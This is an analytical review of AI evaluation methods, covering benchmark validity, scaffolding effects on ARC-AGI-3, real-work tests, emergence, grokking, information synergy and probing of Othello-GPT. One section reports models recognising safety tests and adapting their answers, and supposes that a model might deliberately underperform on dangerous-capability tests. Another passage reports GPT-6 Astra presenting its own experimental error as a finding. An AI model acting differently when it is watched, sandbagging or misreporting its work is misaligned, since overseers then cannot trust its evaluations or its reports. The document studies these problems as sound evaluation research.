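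Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks. The puzzles include detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. So size explains part of the agreement between tests, but much of it remains.

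In the standard latent factor model, a single factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's version, which uses an S-shaped curve and a term for model size, three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of several steps. A version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size found almost the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the change in the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor. The results therefore do not support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by model size.

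In a second experiment, Kearns left out one set of puzzles at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the missing set. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method that ignores errors peculiar to each test. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of it comes from one set of puzzles. But on all 19 sets, both methods beat a prediction from model size alone, which had an average error of 3.56. The scores therefore reflect something that carries over from one test to another.

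The ability that carries over between tests may still not be the one they are named after. Every puzzle was multiple choice, so skill at handling that format would also show up as a shared factor. The sample of models also lacked variety. An earlier study of the same leaderboard, by Ilić and Gignac, reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, whereas Kearns dropped only the 181 with incomplete results. Correlations can show that a set of tests measures more than one thing, but to find out what the tests measure, researchers have to vary the conditions and see when the models fail.

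### How the setup changes the score

A model can score very differently on the same questions depending on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules by acting. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software ARC Prize uses for all companies' models, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own software. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

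The gap persisted in the next version. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quotes ARC Prize's verified results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives a figure for Anthropic's leading model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
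| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | (not applicable) |

Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra raised the score by less than 8 points on the standard setup, while changing the setup raised it by about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent with Claude Fable 5.2's 79 per cent would also put the two models in the wrong order, since Fable 5.2 scores higher when both use the standard software.

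The software vendor MindStudio attributes the difference to memory, because OpenAI's setup retains the model's reasoning between steps. A model that loses its reasoning after every move may have to work out the rules of the game again. If OpenAI's products also retain this reasoning, OpenAI's setup is the better guide to what customers will get. But MindStudio objects that OpenAI's launch chart compared the 99.9 per cent score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions.

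Which score to use depends on the claim. Someone deciding whether a model could be dangerous needs the best result that a determined user could obtain, because that user will not keep to the standard software. Someone comparing two models needs equal conditions, or at least equal effort spent on adapting the setup to each. Strictly speaking, the capability belongs to the model together with its software, so the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra solves ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete unless it also specifies the software. According to MindStudio, ARC Prize describes a perfect score as a step change in interactive reasoning, not as proof of general intelligence.

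### From benchmarks to real work

Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one flawed test, but it can hide large differences. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

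Epoch has also tested six models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of the standard on average, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2. No model fully met the standard on any task.

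A percentage score is easy to misread. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that in an earlier round, a score of 65 per cent meant that the work satisfied 65 per cent of the items on the graders' list. Epoch would have rejected or revised every such piece of work from a human. The missing items may also be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the answers of the models it was studying too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that supplied a correct experiment and asked for an analysis would not have revealed this weakness.

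Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results overstate how useful models are. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. But Epoch's study has its own problem of construct validity, because it used few tasks (11 in the October round), all from one organisation, and different tasks might have produced a different gap. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they found it poor at software engineering.

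"Real work" is therefore a construct too, and two tests of it can disagree about which model is better. In a third test, the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare a model's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best model at the index's launch. An employer would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from any of these averages.

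### When the model suspects a test

Test scores are also harder to interpret when a model can tell a test from ordinary use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its newer models often can, and that they may then give the answers evaluators expect. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

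If a model can recognise tests, a clean record could be much weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose that an unsafe model misbehaves in half of the tests that it mistakes for real use, and never in those that it recognises as tests. If it recognised none of them, its chance of a clean record over 20 tests would be about one in a million. If it recognised 96 per cent, it would misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests, and that chance would rise to 67 per cent. A clean record would then do little to distinguish it from a safe model. The real effect may be smaller, because a model that mentions the possibility of a test may not believe it is being tested, or may not act differently if it does.

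A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model cannot find a real flaw in a program merely by guessing that the evaluators want one found, so a success is still evidence of ability. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test of dangerous skills might deliberately do badly. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, it would not have tried. A rule that treats a model as safe because it scored below some threshold could therefore clear a model that has the dangerous skill.

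Testers can make their environments more realistic, or compare results from tests the model appears to recognise as tests with results from those it doesn't. This comparison relies on the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Evidence from inside the network could help, if researchers can find it.

### Whether performance is enough

Even if a test is not too narrow, too familiar or too easy to recognise, there is still the question of whether good performance on it is enough to show a capability. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw no good reason to ask more of a machine than of other people, whose thinking we also infer from what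 they say and do. Unlike a fixed benchmark, his test also lets the interrogator ask about anything and follow up on a suspicious answer.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them in a machine. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would pass an hour-long test, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. It only looks things up, and the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

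No one could build Block's machine, which stores every sensible conversation. If a conversation offered just ten sensible choices at each of 100 words, there would be 10^100 conversations to store, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good defence of his argument, but the size of the table matters a great deal to testers. A physical system that does well in a long and unrestricted conversation must be using something more compact than a complete list, so its success is evidence about its mechanism as well as its behaviour. Success on a fixed benchmark doesn't provide the same evidence, because a large model could store the answers to MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

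Defenders of performance tests can also argue that a mechanism is worth knowing about only if it helps to predict behaviour in new conditions. Kalaitzidis's condition for rejecting the audit implies much the same. Block's machine is an example of a mechanism that does help. Someone who had only read its conversations would expect it to carry on sensibly into a second hour, but anyone who knew about the table could predict that it wouldn't, because the table has no replies beyond the first hour.

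Block's supporters can answer by making the table unlimited, so that the machine never runs out of replies. It would then behave exactly like an intelligent speaker in every possible conversation, and knowing how it worked would tell us nothing further about what it will say. If it still seems to understand nothing, then understanding involves more than performance. So a claim of cognitive significance may need evidence about how a system works, even when that evidence doesn't improve any prediction of its behavior. For practical significance, defenders of performance tests have the better argument, just as a checked proof is equally useful to mathematicians whatever produced it.

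Nobody can test a system in every condition, and knowing its mechanism is most useful for predicting how it will behave in the untested ones. A model that adds by carrying digits should correctly add many numbers it has never seen, unlike one that has memorised sums. If researchers found the carrying procedure inside a network, they could predict success on four-digit sums before trying any. If the prediction failed, either the procedure was less general than they thought or the network was not using it.

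## Whether the model's internal workings have reorganised

To find out whether training has given a network a new kind of organisation, researchers have to look inside it and know what to look for. Krakauer and colleagues look for a few summary variables that make the remaining details unnecessary. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, look for information that the parts of a system carry jointly and no part carries alone.

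### Summaries that replace the details

The idea of summary variables comes from physics. In "More Is Different", Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. Large systems need their own concepts. For example, the basic laws favour no direction in space, yet the atoms of a crystal line up in particular directions, and a physicist has to describe the crystal in terms of those directions. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to refer to such new variables and the rules for how they change.

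The new variables have to screen off the old ones. Let X be the full list of a network's activations, V a short summary calculated from X, and Y what the network does next. V screens off X if

P(Y | V, X) = P(Y | V)

where the vertical bar means "given". In words, anyone who knows the summary predicts the behaviour just as well as someone who also knows every activation. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever at least two of its three detectors fire. Once we know that two have fired, learning which two doesn't change the prediction, so the count screens off the individual detectors.

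The formula alone is too easy to satisfy. It holds trivially when V is the complete list of activations, and also when V is the network's final answer, because the activations add no information about the answer once it is known. A useful V has to be much shorter than X and describe a stage of the computation before the output. In real networks the two probabilities will be only roughly equal, so researchers have to say how much of the behaviour V predicts.

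Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a shorter description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation needs a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms a compressed internal representation and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
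4. Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can put together a much larger range of data.
5. Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help the system with others.

Requiring "at least some" of the five conditions is loose, because a model could meet the generalisation condition on test scores alone. But they also say that any claim of emergence needs, at minimum, a shorter description that still predicts the system, so the five conditions are best read as places to look for such a description.

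Krakauer and colleagues apply this requirement to double descent, in which some networks' error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the networks grow. They reject other researchers' proposal that this is a case of emergence, because simple linear regression can produce the same pattern. They are more impressed by unpublished work in which Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of a network's weights changed form at the peak of the error. Unlike the error curve alone, that change is evidence of a new internal organisation.

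### Why trained systems face a higher bar

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, a property that arises once enough silicon and oxygen atoms have bonded. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which get much of their complexity from a complex environment. For a language model, that environment is its training text.

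Krakauer and colleagues think that claims about knowledge-in systems need more evidence, since training adjusts every weight individually towards a target. In the extreme case, the training text would act as a program, and the model would acquire an internal counterpart for every regularity in it without forming any summary. The comparison with freezing water is also weak, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas a "larger" language model usually has more parameters and has also been trained on more text, with all the facts and patterns it contains. Krakauer and colleagues therefore require researchers to identify both the small-scale mechanism and the large-scale property it produces. Biologists can do this for flocks of birds, where each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours' direction and stays close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles.

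This argument justifies requiring stronger evidence, but not a different definition. If a few variables predict what a network does, they do so regardless of how training produced them. Krakauer and colleagues accept this, since their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocks and the visual system.

Some systems are hard to place on either side. Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a grid of cells to tell well-formed arithmetic expressions from badly formed ones. Every cell follows the same rule and receives input only from its neighbours and the two symbols for its row and column. Training corrected the output of just one cell, which classified the whole expression. The rest of the grid nevertheless settled into a pattern that correlated (r = 0.71) with the table a standard parsing algorithm would fill in. After training on expressions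 of up to 12 symbols, the grid made no errors on test expressions of 1,000 symbols, although it failed on deeply nested brackets until Wei added more of them to the training data. On two languages simple enough to need no such table, the grid formed almost no pattern. The shared rule came from training, which is knowledge put in, but the pattern arose from interactions between identical cells, much as a crystal's structure arises from interactions between its particles.

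Even a well-supported case of emergence would show only that a model has a capability, not that it is intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for using compact ideas across many problems, as when physicists apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A network can reorganise around a neat solution to one problem but be unable to use that solution for anything else.

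### Grokking as a worked example

The clearest known reorganisation took place in a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind most language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition. The network had to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

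There are 12,769 ordered pairs of such numbers, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds.

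1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles with rules from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). Since a full turn brings an angle back to where it started, this takes care of the remainder.
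3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. But at frequency 35 the wrong answer scores −0.99, and its total over all five frequencies is about 1.4 if they count equally, compared with 5 for the right answer.

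This comes close to screening off. The network has more than 200,000 weights, yet a sum of the five cosines, each multiplied by a fitted constant, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8, so most of what the sum left out was noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

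Once the researchers knew the procedure, they used two measures to look for traces of it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the new procedure would do without interference. Excluded loss is the loss when those five are removed, so it measures how much the network depends on them. Both measures changed steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low.

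On this evidence, training had three phases. In the first, the network memorised the training pairs. In the second, it built the general procedure alongside the memorised answers. In the third, the test score jumped as weight decay, a part of the training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains the delay by saying that the memorised answers were noise that hid the general procedure until it was strong enough relative to them.

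The reorganisation was therefore gradual and largely complete before the score jumped, so dating it by the score would put it too late. By the standards of Krakauer and colleagues, the sines and cosines are a novel basis that the network uses to compress the task. Scaling played no part, since the network stayed the same size throughout.

### How far the example carries

Later studies ask whether other networks reorganise in the same way. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons that share a frequency cancel out one another's errors, in a kind of majority vote. The researchers also proved, for a simplified version of the network, that frequencies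 compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned wins. The frequency a particular neuron uses therefore depends on chance, but the network uses frequencies in every run. A coarse description of the network is more stable than a detailed one, as Anderson's view would lead us to expect.

How similar two networks look depends on how abstractly researchers describe them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found apparently different circuits in networks with different designs or training settings, some using far more frequencies than others. The paper proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers them all. Researchers are still studying why training produces frequencies at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the ability of frequencies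 to represent the task doesn't guarantee that training will find them, and tries to derive them from the statistics of the training data.

Internal measures are also specific to the mechanism, so a measure designed for one task may miss a reorganisation in another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracks grokking in modular addition by how few frequencies dominate the weights. For modular multiplication, a measure of whether the weights favour sines or cosines works better.

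Language models are a much harder case. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the evidence in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find no demonstration that numerical results from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale training, which differs in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes through the data. They do describe similar sequences of events. In one study, a language model developed attention patterns that followed sentence structure before it improved on a test of grammar, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement.

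Induction heads are another example. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and an induction head is one that helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B C" has appeared and the text now reads "A B", the induction head makes the model more likely to predict C. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models became much better at using earlier text in the same period, though the overall loss curve had only a small bump.

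A model's performance can jump even when its parts change gradually. Barez and colleagues report an experiment in which many heads developed this behaviour gradually and their contributions added up to an abrupt improvement. They also warn that nearly all the evidence of internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers find the finished mechanism first and then look for it in saved copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues did the same, so their measures explain the jump but did not forecast it. A related theory holds that the general procedure replaces memorising because it needs smaller weights. This theory has passed a stricter test, since it correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general procedure goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

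### Several abilities from one structure

Grokking depends on showing a network the same examples thousands of times, while language models see much of their text only once or a few times. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studied a small transformer that received new examples at every step. The paper calls a capability emergent if three things happen as data, compute or model size increases.

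1. Performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly.
2. Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
3. The model acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and the improvement goes along with learning that structure.

Intuitively, tasks that improve together probably depend on something they share. To test this, Lubana and colleagues invented a language with two structures that tasks could share, a grammar and a set of rules about which words go together. Under these rules, a man could be tall or walk, but a telephone could not. The model had to write sentences, unscramble sentences and build sentences around given words.

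The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and shortly afterwards it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and building them around given words. It took much longer to learn which descriptions suit which things. The researchers estimated that memory alone could produce a score of at most about 20 per cent on this, but the model eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent, so it must have been inferring combinations it had never seen.

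They explain this last stage with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join up as links form at random. Every sentence that pairs a thing with a property adds a link between them. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the model can infer that a lawyer may have other properties it has seen only with "man". With few links, there are many small clusters and such inferences fail. Above a threshold, one cluster suddenly takes in a large share of the words. For E things and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) links. Each class in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold was about 400 of the 162,000 possible links.

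The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the training needed. The experimental results matched this when the task was choosing suitable descriptions. When the task was unscrambling sentences that contain such descriptions, the delay grew with the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would take eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things. They correctly predicted when the model acquires a structure, but not when it can use that structure for a particular task.

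Their third condition resembles the requirement of Krakauer and colleagues, but it is weaker in one respect. They detected the structures mainly through behaviour, by checking whether the model's sentences obeyed the grammar and the rules about words. Apart from changes in the attention patterns, the study gives little direct evidence of what formed inside the network. The first condition is stricter than Krakauer and colleagues would want, since they allow a new organisation to form gradually. The second is a useful addition because a flaw in one scoring rule could make one task jump, but is less likely to explain why several tasks with different scoring rules jump together.

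### Information that no single part carries

Riedl and Rosas start from the idea that a whole can be more than the sum of its parts. They make this precise with partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, the decomposition is

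I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundant information, which either source provides alone. Un₁ and Un₂ are unique to one source. Syn is synergy, which only the two together provide. We can measure I(X₁; Y), which equals Red + Un₁, and I(X₂; Y), which equals Red + Un₂. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the method needs one more rule. A common choice is the minimum-information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values:

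Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Logic gates are useful examples because we can work them out by hand. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits. An XOR gate outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one bit gives no information about the output, since the other is equally likely to match it or not, but the two bits together determine the output. The single-source values are therefore 0, redundancy is 0, and the whole bit of information is synergy.

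An AND gate outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about its output is −¼log₂¼ − ¾log₂¾ = 0.811 bits. If the first bit is 0, the output must be 0. If the first bit is 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the first bit therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so it provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The second bit provides the same amount. By the minimum rule, redundancy is 0.311 bits, neither bit provides unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

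The table adds a third case, in which the output simply lists the two bits.

| Output | Both bits together | Each bit alone | Redundancy | Unique to each bit | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A list of both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, each bit provides information only about its own place in the list, so most people would call all of that information unique. The minimum rule instead reports one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, though the bits don't interact. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule can find redundancy between unrelated sources and that it gives an upper limit on redundancy. The equations imply that it also gives an upper limit on synergy. A result of zero therefore rules synergy out, but a positive result may depend on the choice of rule.

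In their appendix, Riedl and Rosas apply a different measure to the AND gate. It counts only the information a signal could give about the output while revealing nothing about either input bit alone. The best such signal is whether the two bits match. If they don't, the output is 0, and if they do, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. This gives 0.311 bits of synergy instead of 0.5. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no measure is best for every purpose, and they sensibly advise researchers to report at least two. A synergy figure therefore has little meaning without the name of the measure used.

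### Synergy among attention heads and agents

Riedl and Rosas call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for the task. They apply this definition at several scales, and for the inside of language models they rely on a 2026 study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Rosas. The researchers recorded the size of each attention head's output token by token, then decomposed the information that every pair of heads carried about their joint future. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. The pattern appeared in several families of models but not in networks with random weights, so training must have produced it.

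Disabling the heads with the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones. This is good evidence that these heads matter, though disabling redundant heads should do less harm anyway, because other heads carry the same information. The method also records only the size of each head's output, not its content, and it misses synergy that appears only among three or more heads.

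At the scale of groups, Riedl had ten AI agents each propose a whole number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They did not know how many agents there were or what the others had guessed. One of the tests compares how well the group's error V predicts its own later value with how well the individual agents' guesses X₁, …, Xₙ predict it:

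Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum of I(Xₖ now; V later) over all the agents

A positive Ψ suggests that the group carries information beyond what its members carry separately. A negative value is inconclusive, because when several agents share information, the formula subtracts it more than once. Ψ was significantly positive, and so was the result of a separate test for synergy between pairs of agents.

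Agents with no special instructions, however, showed strong synergy but little coordination. Giving them different personalities made their roles more stable, and telling them to think about what the others might do also made the roles complementary. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did, presumably because a group needs both a shared aim and a division of labour. Emergence in this sense is therefore a poor guide to practical significance.

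Riedl and Rosas also predict that, during grokking, redundancy dominates while a network memorises and synergy takes over abruptly when the test score jumps. By their own criterion, the prediction fails if the balance drifts smoothly along with accuracy on the training examples. Nanda and colleagues' results suggest a third possibility, that the balance shifts gradually during the long plateau after the network has fitted its training examples and before it does well on new ones. Measuring synergy in copies of the network saved during training could show which of these happens. An abrupt shift at the jump would suggest that synergy tracks the removal of the memorised answers more closely than the building of the general procedure.

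### Logic gates and dangerous capabilities

A system can have either screening off or synergy without the other. Suppose a thousand neurons all carry the same number, and the network's answer depends on it. One variable then summarises all of them, but there is no synergy, because each neuron provides all the information. Now suppose a table assigns a random answer to each of the 12,769 pairs in the modular addition task. Either number alone gives little information about the answer, so the minimum rule gives about 6 bits of synergy, but no description of the table is shorter than the table itself.

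The obvious objection to defining emergence by synergy is that an XOR gate has as much synergy as a one-bit output allows, yet nobody would call its behaviour an emergent capability. Riedl and Rosas could answer that synergy is necessary for emergence but not sufficient. But when they discuss people working with AI, they treat positive synergy as exactly what their criterion demands. If synergy is only necessary, testing for it can rule out emergence but cannot establish it.

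The same difficulty arises with grokking. If the two numbers to be added are the sources and the correct remainder is the target, neither number alone gives any information about the remainder, so the synergy is log₂113, or 6.8 bits. Any system that always answers correctly has this much synergy, including one that has memorised every pair. Synergy between inputs therefore describes the task, not how a network performs it. To detect a reorganisation, researchers have to measure synergy between parts of the network. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that their theory does not determine whether those parts should be neurons, heads or layers.

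The formula for screening off doesn't exclude the XOR gate either, because the gate's output is a one-bit summary that makes its two inputs unnecessary. Krakauer and colleagues can exclude the gate only by also requiring a new organisation with a shorter description. The gate fails that requirement because it has worked as designed from the start and its complete description is only four lines long. The worked example of grokking meets the requirement, since a formula with five constants replaced a large network that had previously worked differently.

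Their criterion can miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose a language model can guide someone through making a biological weapon because it has absorbed hundreds of separate facts and laboratory tricks. There may be no small set of variables that predicts its answers, in which case the capability is not emergent in their sense. It could also lack synergy, if single components store the crucial facts. Neither would make it less dangerous. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. The capability depended heavily on the training data, whether or not the network would have reorganised to store that knowledge.

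This objection applies to using the criterion for decisions about risk, which Krakauer and colleagues do not propose. It does not affect the criterion's use as a test of scientific significance. Even in that use, failing to find summary variables is weak evidence that none exist. Nanda and colleagues needed a detailed analysis to find five frequencies in a one-layer network, and nobody has examined a large language model so completely.

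Researchers who claim that a network has reorganised should therefore name the summary variables and report how much of the network's behaviour they predict on new inputs. They should also show that the same variables predict much less of the behaviour of an earlier or smaller version of the network. Without that comparison, they may have found an organisation, but they have not shown that it is new.

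## Whether an internal structure does the work credited to it

A network can contain an orderly structure that has no effect on its output. In the grokking example, removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, so the researchers knew that the frequencies mattered. Claims about internal structure often begin with weaker evidence, such as a pattern of activations that matches something outside the network. Researchers then have to find out whether the network uses the pattern.

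### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They proceed as follows.

1. Choose a property whose correct value they know, such as whether a square on a game board is empty.
2. Run the network on many inputs, recording one layer's activations and the correct value each time.
3. Train the probe to predict the value from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
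4. Test the probe on new inputs and compare its accuracy with a baseline.

A linear probe scores each possible value with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the value with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has its own layer of neurons, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

A successful probe shows that information about the property is present, but this can be trivially true. In a board game, the moves so far determine the position, so any activations that preserve the list of moves also contain all the information about the board. The probe's accuracy measures how easily a probe of that kind can extract that information.

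An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations to see its effects. Researchers first predict how the output should change if the network uses the structure. They then alter the structure partway through the network's calculation, let it finish and compare the output with their prediction. They can delete the structure to test whether the network needs it, or change what it represents to test whether it can control the output in the expected way. The second test is usually more specific, because many kinds of damage lower a score, but few produce exactly the answers that would be right in a different situation.

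### The Othello experiments

The best-known use of both methods is on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network received only lists of moves, with each square represented by an arbitrary token, and no information about the board or the rules.

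After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorising whole games cannot explain this, because a second network, trained with all games starting from one of the four possible opening moves left out, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games it had not seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7 per cent in the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent in the untrained network.

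To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the change in each later layer, since the network would otherwise partly restore the original board. They took the network's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each illegal move counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal one, so the network got about one move wrong in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that could never occur in a real game, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59, a result that stored responses to familiar positions would not produce.

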